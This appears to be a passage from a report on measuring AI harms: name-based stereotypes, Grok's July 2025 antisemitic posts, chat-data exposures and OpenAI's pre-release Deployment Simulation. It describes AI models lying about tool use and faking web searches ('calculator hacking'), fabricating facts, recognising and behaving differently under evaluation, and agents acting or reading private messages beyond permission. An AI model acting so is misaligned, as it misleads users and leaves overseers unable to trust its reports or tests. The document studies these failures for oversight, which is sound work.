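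Training made a larger difference. The researchers compared four finished models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. The finished models' stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

If the overall rate was at most 0.1% and ChatGPT knew a name in 15% of chats, at most about 150 chats in a million would have contained a net gender stereotype because of the name. That is a count of answers, and the researchers could not observe what users did with them.

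### Did people agree with the grader?

The researchers asked a diverse group of online workers to rate some of the same pairs, using answers to public prompts to protect users' privacy.

| Names compared | Correlation between grader and people | Pairs on which they leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
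| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The agreement on gender is strong, but the test used only 50 pairs, which the researchers had spread across the full range of the grader's scores. The test shows that people usually see a stereotype too when the grader gives a high score. It can't show how many stereotypes the grader missed in ordinary traffic, where nearly all scores are close to zero.

GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. It also agreed less with people on race, so it may be worse at recognising racial stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues also tried graders from other companies and concluded that they did not agree substantially better with people. The one clear exception in their results was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on Hispanic names, with a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's.

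### What a name can't reveal

The study also tested for unequal quality of help by having GPT-4o rate answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and found no statistically significant difference by gender or race. But both answers in a pair respond to the same words, while in real life people from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and others in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English, a difference that swapping Emily for Lakisha on a fluent prompt cannot detect.

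All the prompts were in English, and the names came largely from US sources. The study covered two genders and four racial groups but left out age and social class, which are harder to infer from first names. Matched pairs of prompts could cover some of these gaps, but it becomes harder to make the two prompts equivalent. If a tester asks a question in English and in Tagalog and the Tagalog answer is worse, the reason might be a clumsy translation of the question.

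An assistant can also have a low score without being fair or useful. The researchers point out that a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias.

### Newer tests of bias

OpenAI still used a version of the name test in 2026. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, describes more than 600 prompts to which GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers. The user gives a typically male or female name, then asks for something like a fairy tale. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten.

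| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

The scores have no stated unit, which makes them hard to compare with the 2024 study. GPT-5.5's score means 1.12% if the scores are fractions, more than ten times the earlier ceiling of 0.1%, but it is well below that ceiling if they are percentages. The scores are more useful for comparing these four models, but only for large differences. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as statistically indistinguishable, although GPT-5.5's score is 27% higher.

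Dividing by ten is also a crude correction. OpenAI chose the prompts because an older model did badly on them. A newer model may have different weaknesses that the set doesn't cover, in which case the corrected score would be too low.

The card for GPT-5.6 repeats the test but gives OpenAI's results only as a chart. Both cards cite the 2024 name study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't include the study in its reference list, though that alone doesn't show that the company has stopped testing names. The Astra card reports how the model handles forbidden requests that combine text and images, including a drop in its hate score that was not statistically significant. This kind of test checks whether a single answer is acceptable, so it would pass both Mary's answer and John's.

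Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes an OpenAI test that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five ideological perspectives. An automated grader looked for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI estimated the rate of biased responses in real-world use at below 0.01%. The prompts are less closely matched than those in the name study. A hostile question and a friendly one about the same policy are different questions, so some difference between the answers may be justified.

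### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok replies publicly to users through an account on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that passes instructions to this account. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

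xAI explained in an apology later that week that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. The company removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, and identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts earlier in the same thread instead of refusing to join in.

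Musk had explained it slightly differently on 9 July, saying Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations partly blamed what users wrote. xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update explains why the posts began when they did, but none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The same model wrote the posts once it received those lines, so its training had not made it safe under a careless instruction.

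xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, also thanks X users whose feedback helped to identify the problem. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. If "morning" also refers to Pacific time, at least three hours passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. Faster detection would have helped only if someone had also been ready to switch Grok off.

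### A monthly rate and an hourly alarm

Sixteen hours is about 2% of July. If Grok had posted no hateful replies during the rest of the month, almost half of its replies in those hours would have had to be hateful for the monthly rate to reach 1%. This is an extreme case of the clustering described in the first section.

For example, imagine an assistant that posts 100,000 replies an hour, ten of which are normally hateful. A fault multiplies the hateful replies by ten for 16 hours. (These figures are invented and don't describe Grok.)

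| | Normal hour | Faulty hour | Whole of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100,000 | 100,000 | 74,400,000 |
| Hateful replies | 10 | 100 | 8,880 |
| Rate | 0.010% | 0.100% | 0.012% |

The monthly rate rises only from 0.010% to 0.012%, which an operator might ignore. The figure is also not available until August, after the fault has ended.

An hourly alarm avoids both problems. If it goes off at 25 or more hateful replies in an hour, and normal hours vary only by chance, there will be a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The alarm is practically certain to go off in the first faulty hour. If staff need one more hour to switch the assistant off, it will have posted about 200 hateful replies instead of 1,600.

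This assumes that the operator grades every reply. If it grades a random 1%, it will find an average of one hateful reply per faulty hour and one every ten normal hours. An alarm set to go off at three hateful replies in an hour would have only a 74% chance of going off during the 16 hours, and would give a false alarm about once every nine months. For a short fault, a cheap grader that checks every reply can be more useful than a careful one that checks a small sample.

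The cheap grader can help detect a fault even if it is too inaccurate to estimate the rate of hateful replies. Suppose it catches 90% of hateful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a normal hour it will flag about 109 replies, 100 of them wrongly, so the flagged rate is about 11 times the true rate. In a faulty hour it will flag about 190. An alarm set at 150 flags an hour would rarely go off in a normal hour but would almost always catch the fault within the first faulty hour. False flags matter less for the alarm because their number stays about the same from hour to hour. The alarm would fail if the fault also made hateful replies harder for the grader to recognise, for instance by making Grok use coded insults.

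Hourly alarms are poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the number of hateful replies rose from 10 to 13 an hour and stayed there, the alarm set at 25 would go off only once or twice a month, and staff might dismiss it. The monthly count would rise from 7,440 to 9,672, far more than chance could explain, so an operator needs both an hourly alarm and a monthly count. Real traffic varies more than these examples because news events and organised trolling can change what users ask, so a working alarm would need a higher limit or a baseline that changes with the traffic.

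An alarm like this also wouldn't detect the stereotypes in the name study, because each answer would look normal no matter when it was given. To detect them, the operator would have to keep generating matched answers in the background.

### Who decides what counts as discriminatory

Nearly everyone would count praise of Hitler as hateful, but a matched pair can be harder to judge. In the name study, the model sometimes recommended an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against this. One is that an assistant should ignore the name because it can't reliably infer someone's background from it. The other is that tailored answers might be more useful to users on average, even if some guesses are wrong. Tailoring would be worse for the people who receive the wrong guesses, and they may belong to groups that already put up with such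 assumptions elsewhere.

Operators currently make most of these decisions. They can see the traffic and test a change before releasing it, which outsiders usually can't. OpenAI based its political test on its own rulebook for ChatGPT, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. A company that writes the definition, builds the test and supplies the grader can lower its bias score by changing any of the three.

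Some people want governments to decide. A US executive order in July 2025 was meant to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that it was unclear how companies could comply. The best argument for such rules is that voters can remove politicians but not the employees who write a chatbot's instructions. However, governments also have their own interests, which is the best argument against the rules. For example, Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

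Musk has complained that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. If he is right, a developer who doesn't correct for this is also making a political choice. But a correction can go wrong, as xAI's line about political correctness did.

A third option is to let the people affected judge. For its racial comparisons, the name study recruited equal numbers of raters from the two groups being compared, which gives a minority group more weight than a random sample of the public would. But the researchers averaged the ratings. If every Hispanic rater saw a stereotype in a pair of answers and no White rater did, the average would be 50%, the same as if half of each group had seen one. Publishing the two groups' ratings separately would show such disagreements.

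*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against enforcing particular outcomes for now, because researchers know too little about how development decisions affect fairness in use. It recommends that companies deploying assistants disclose information about their users and about personalisation, and test rigorously for fairness. People who disagree about the Asian restaurant could then at least apply their own definitions to the same evidence. But disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to fix problems found in testing, and outsiders couldn't repeat the count unless an operator shared real answers or let them generate their own.

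## Inadvertent data exposure: ChatGPT's leaks and shared conversations

People tell assistants things they would tell few others, so a conversation can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. This can happen by accident in four ways:

- Software faults: the ordinary software around the model shows one user's data to another.
- Confusing sharing settings: a user makes a conversation public without realising it.
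- Excessive access: an assistant that can search files or messages retrieves something it should have left alone, or that the user has no right to see.
- Repeated training data: the model reproduces private details from the text it learned from.

ChatGPT's best-known exposures came from a software fault in 2023 and a sharing setting in 2025.

### The caching bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to a cache. The cache stored frequently used data so that the servers didn't have to check the main database for every request.

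The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. The leak then took four steps:

1. A server requested user A's data but cancelled the request before collecting the answer.
2. The answer stayed in the connection, which went back into the pool.
3. A request for user B's data used the same connection and collected A's answer.
4. Usually the answer was the wrong type of data, and B got an error. If the type happened to match, B saw A's data.

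Cancellations rose sharply after OpenAI changed its servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time. Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers.

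The 1.2% is a share of the paying subscribers who were active in those nine hours, and OpenAI did not publish how many there were. If there were 100,000, the bug put 1,200 people's details at risk. OpenAI believes strangers saw the details of far fewer, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page at the wrong time. It gave no figure for exposed chat titles.

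OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and contacted the affected subscribers. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which should catch other caching faults too. The language model was not involved in the leak. Grading every conversation that day would not have revealed it, because the data appeared in the chat history, on the subscription page and in emails.

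### Shared chats in search results

Most assistants let users share a conversation by creating a link. The link is too long and random to guess, but anyone who has it can read the conversation. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) shows the window that ChatGPT used in mid-2025. A checkbox under the link was labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller text explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default, and Fast Company Middle East notes that ChatGPT also displayed a warning not to share sensitive information.

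Journalists at Fast Company nevertheless found nearly 4,500 shared chats through Google, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations*. Many contained no identifying details, but some gave names, locations and personal circumstances. OpenAI soon announced it would remove the option, saying it made accidental sharing too easy. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that the company disabled it the next morning.

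404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher then collected nearly 100,000 of these chats. They included confidential contracts and relationship problems, but also many requests for LinkedIn posts. The new count was more than 20 times the old one because the search was more thorough. Neither count gives the number of people affected, since one user may have shared several chats and one chat may describe several people. The counts also don't separate accidental from deliberate publication.

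Willison disagrees with some commentators who thought the label was too clear to misread. He argues that users had to know how secret links and search engines work to understand the box, and that many people click through any question that stands between them and their goal. Users could also reasonably assume that the box meant something else, since hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear in Google's search results.

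The design didn't have to confuse many people. Willison puts ChatGPT's users at over a billion, so even if every one of the 100,000 chats came from a different person, at most 0.01% of users were affected. A fairer denominator would be the number of people who opened the sharing window, which OpenAI did not publish. Clearer wording might not have been enough either. Willison praises the text beside Meta AI's "Post to feed" button, which explains that anyone can see the post, but people had still published embarrassing chats there. (Meta may have improved the text after those reports.)

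Other assistants have had similar problems. Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok chats in search engines after users clicked "share", according to Daily Security Review's *Thousands of Grok AI Chats Leaked, Transcripts Indexed Publicly*. In July 2026, Reddit users found hundreds of Claude chats through Google. IANS Research's *Claude Share Feature Allowed Chats to Appear in Search Results* (2026) notes that the pages lacked a "noindex" tag, an instruction to search engines to leave a page out of their results. Some of the chats reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*).

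Anthropic says in Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) that a shared chat becomes searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can see it. If so, a user who sends a link to one friend could lose control over who sees the chat if the friend posts the link on a forum.

Links can also become public without anyone posting them. Meta released an AI agent called Muse in September 2026, and the following month the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 addresses of shared Muse chats with a single query. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that opening a shared link added its address to a searchable record of visited web addresses. The chats contained loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents. Meta told reporters it had shut off the feature.

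Removing a page from search results doesn't delete it. Nolan found that many of the Claude links still worked after they disappeared from Google. Archived copies can last even longer. Varonis' *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* reports that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, excludes chats shared under ChatGPT's current web address but still shows some from an older one.

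### Assistants with access to files and messages

Companies that use Microsoft's Copilot Chat can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. In early 2026 a code error made Copilot ignore the policy for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). CPO Magazine says the fault may have affected emails from before 20 February. TechInformed could not tell from copies of Microsoft's incident notices when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

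CPO Magazine also reports that Microsoft considered the error a "non-issue". One argument for this view is that people normally use Copilot on their own mailbox, so most summaries would have shown them emails they had written themselves. But a company may apply the label specifically to keep an email away from AI tools. Whether the case counts as data exposure depends on whether an unauthorised person must see the data or an unauthorised program need only process it.

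A similar question arose when Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Reuters reproduced the behaviour with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and settings meant for people with disabilities. Meta responded that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Even if that is true, the employee could reasonably have been surprised, because a person can allow access to notifications without realising that they contain private messages.

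An assistant can also cause an exposure without handling the data itself. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), a Meta employee asked a technical question on a company forum, and a colleague used an internal agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer without permission, and an employee who followed the advice accidentally opened company and user data to unauthorised colleagues. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to the database entry, which rests on one article from The Verge, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta confirmed that an incident took place and rated it second-highest for severity on its internal scale.

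This exposure began with confidently stated misinformation, so two operators might reasonably classify it under different harms. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups it with AI agents and cybersecurity, so a reader who counted only the privacy group would miss it.

### A leak or an invention?

Muse once gave a Meta employee the balances of two bank accounts, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57, during his regular chat about fishing weather, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts belonged to someone else. Meta told Reuters that many of the messages employees had flagged as mix-ups were hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether Muse had leaked or invented the information.

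If the balances were real, this was a data exposure, and if they were invented, it was a false answer that probably did little damage. Meta, unlike outsiders, could check whether any user had connected accounts at the same two banks with those balances. A match on both, to the cent, would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The same difficulty arises when a model repeats its training data. If a model prints a plausible name and phone number, it may have memorised them or made them up, and the developer has to search the training data to find out. None of the cases above clearly involved memorised data. A rate per message does make some sense for memorised data, because every answer is another chance for the model to repeat it. A developer can also estimate this rate before release by generating many answers and searching them for passages from the training data.

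### Counting events and people

A rate per message is not very informative for the other kinds of exposure, because there are few events, they vary enormously in size, and some never appear in a message.

| Exposure | Published size | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT caching bug, 2023 | 1.2% of Plus subscribers active at the time | 9 hours |
| ChatGPT shared chats, 2025 | Nearly 100,000 chats | Not published |
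| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | Not published | About a month or more |
| Meta's internal agent, 2026 | Not published | About 2 hours |
| Claude shared chats, 2026 | Hundreds of chats | Not published |
| Muse shared chats, 2026 | Over 6,800 links | Not published |

None of these sizes is a number of people, and the choice of unit can make one event look much larger than another. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open to the public, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that anyone misused the files. The 302.ai exposure was about 2,600 times as large as the Muse one if we compare 302.ai's files with Muse's links, but only about 21 times as large if we compare 302.ai's chat logs with those links.

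To see how one event can dominate an average, imagine an operator that has 20 exposures in a year.

| Number of events | People affected by each | Total people |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 20 | | 504,150 |

The average event affected about 25,000 people, but 19 of the 20 affected 1,000 or fewer. If the assistant handled a trillion messages that year, one person was affected for every two million messages. Suppose the next year is identical except that the largest event doesn't happen. The rate falls to one person for every 241 million messages, a 121-fold improvement, although the number of events fell only from 20 to 19. If the operator had instead prevented the 15 smallest events, the original rate would have fallen by just 0.03%.

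Large events may also be too infrequent for a yearly figure to capture. If this operator has a 10% chance of one each year, the long-run average is 54,150 people a year, but the total in any one year is either 4,150 or 504,150. There is a 59% chance that five years of records contain no large event.

An operator can avoid these problems by listing each event separately, with the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data and the time to detection. Sensitivity matters because a leak of 1,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts could do more harm than a leak of 500,000 chat titles. Time to detection matters because a fault can keep doing harm until someone stops it, as with Grok's hateful posts.

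### When EU law requires a report

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not AI is involved, bases its threshold for such events on risk to people, not on a rate. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, then has to judge the risk.

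| Risk to the people concerned | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | Keep an internal record |
| Some risk | Also report to the data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible |
| Likely to be high | Also tell the affected people without undue delay |

A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain why, and it can send details in stages. A supplier that processes data for another company must alert that company without undue delay. The controller does not have to contact people individually if encryption made the data unreadable, if the controller has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement instead.

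The judgement combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, and harm includes identity theft, financial loss and damage to a person's reputation. The number of people matters, but so do the sensitivity of the data and how easily someone could identify the people in them. Three invented breaches show how this works:

- A company loses an encrypted copy of a million chats but still has the originals and the only key. It probably needs only an internal record.
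- A fault shows 5,000 users' names and email addresses to other users. The company should probably report it to the authority.
- A fault publishes 40 named users' chats about having HIV. The company should report it to the authority and tell the users.

The smallest of these breaches creates the most duties, but a threshold based on the number or share of users affected would rank them in the opposite order.

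One weakness of the system is that the controller first judges the risk itself and may prefer to find it low, although the authority can order it to inform the people affected. Another is that the 72-hour deadline runs only from when the controller becomes aware of the breach, so a company that takes a year to notice one can still report it on time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The higher threshold would make the statistics harder to compare with earlier ones, because the number of reported breaches could fall even if companies protected data no better.

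A user who mistakenly publishes their own chat through a feature that works as designed usually hasn't caused a breach, because no security has failed. *Think before you link*, a note on the Claude links by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly describes a weakness in how organisations govern information, not an intrusion. The operator may still violate a separate GDPR rule that default settings must not make personal data public without the person's intervention. ChatGPT's box was unticked by default, which helps OpenAI's case. It is less clear whether clicking "share" is enough intervention when the page later appears in a search engine.

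If an employee accidentally publishes a chat that contains customers' details, the employer has made an accidental disclosure, which it may have to report even though the assistant worked properly.

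## Estimating harm rates before release: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Most of the rates in the previous sections describe assistants that people were already using. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to estimate such rates before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method Deployment Simulation. The researchers have the new model answer messages that users sent to the old one, and treat the share of bad answers as a forecast. Nobody receives the simulated answers, so the method measures harm potential rather than harmful outcomes.

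### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has tracked before.
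4. The researchers add anything important to their list, then freeze a grader for each behaviour on it. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders stops the company from changing a definition between the forecast and the later measurement, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader misses half of all hateful answers both times, the forecast can match the measurement perfectly while both are half the true rate.

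The new model writes only one answer per conversation, so the simulation leaves out a real user's reply, which might change the conversation's course. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Which conversations the study covers

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason privately before answering. Software removed names and other identifying details before the study used the conversations.

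The graders tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. One of them, "fabricated facts", is narrower than confident misinformation because it covers only claims that are identified as untrue in the model's reasoning. None of the 20 covers data exposure or answers that differ according to the user's name.

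Williams and colleagues excluded chats from OpenAI's own staff and from users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, every conversation with an attached file, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The rates therefore don't cover a lawyer who uploads a contract or a customer who talks to a shop's chatbot built on the API. People may also choose Temporary Chats for the most sensitive topics.

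### Why real conversations look less like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Many tests are easy to recognise by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked it to tell tests from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

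Similarly, GPT-5.2's private reasoning contained mentions of grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests, depending on the group of tests. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure the researchers tried.

This comparison was a fairly easy test of the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. A new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier answers, and it might detect the change in style.

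Models' awareness of being tested has since become a bigger problem for traditional tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The safety-testing organisation Apollo Research found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

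### Predicting rises and falls

Before a release, OpenAI usually tests safety with hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. The failure rate on these prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic, but it might still show whether a problem is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues made 27 comparisons between hard prompts and the simulation, one for each of nine kinds of forbidden content at each of three changes of model.

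| Correct direction | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Extremist content accounts for much of the gap in the first row. Every model had a 0.0% failure rate on hard prompts about extremism, so the prediction from those prompts was always no change, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10.

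The first row also depends on which real rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, which nobody knows before a release. An operator can see only how far the simulated rate has moved. In the published figures, the simulated rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in ten of those, but the real rate changed by that much in only seven. A large simulated change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the real change is often smaller.

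### The test against "no change"

Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A doubling therefore counts the same for rare and common problems, whereas common problems would dominate a measure based on simple differences. They add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so zero cases in 200,000 answers becomes a rate of 0.25 in 100,000.

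OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5 across the 20 behaviours. The table shows seven of these behaviours, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | GPT-5.2's rate | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
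| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

Williams and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that the simulation would beat "no change" overall, but the test did not support it. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

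This test used a different score from multiplicative error, based on how improbable each forecast made the observed count. For a rare behaviour with a real rate θ and a forecast p, the penalty is approximately

θ(x − 1 − ln x), where x = p/θ

With rates per 100,000, the penalty is about 105 for fabricated facts and 73 for calculator hacking. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, compared with 21 times for calculator hacking, but fabricated facts were nine times as common. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were left out, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools, its greatest success, were left out. Because the result depends so heavily on a few behaviours, the test doesn't establish which method is better, but OpenAI has not shown that the simulation predicts rates better overall than copying the last model's.

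The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a forecast of no change becomes less accurate as the change gets larger.

OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already public but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The results above come from the second set. The March forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over predicting "no change" (p = 0.64) or over rates estimated from hard prompts (p = 0.13).

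The researchers also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made "no change" look worse than it was. A second correction improved the estimates from hard prompts. The final comparison with hard prompts favours the simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

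An operator might get better forecasts by using the simulation only to estimate the change between two models. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast was. Across the nine kinds of content with published figures, this adjustment lowers the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25. Nine cases are too few to show that it would work again, especially since the adjustment was chosen after the observed rates were known.

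### Calculator hacking: 1.7 forecast, 35.2 observed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.2 it occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 answers, and the simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. Instead the rate more than tripled, to 35.2. In 700,000 answers, that is about 246 cases rather than the predicted 12.

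To find the cause, Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. The first is a change in what users ask, which they measured by having GPT-5.4 answer both old conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and new ones from its own. The second is a difference between the simulation and the real product, which they measured by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated and real answers to conversations from its own deployment.

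The second source, flaws in the simulation, explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had imitated the product perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of about 21, so flaws in the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main flaw was generating answers with different software from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this, but have not yet published new forecasts for ChatGPT to show how much it helped.

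Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. When the researchers retrospectively ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 answers, it found the behaviour, so running it before the release would have alerted OpenAI. But this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

Changes in what users ask may become a larger source of error if a new model attracts new uses. Even during a single model's deployment, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

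### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At 18 billion messages a week, ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, a behaviour at that limit would occur 90,000 times a week.

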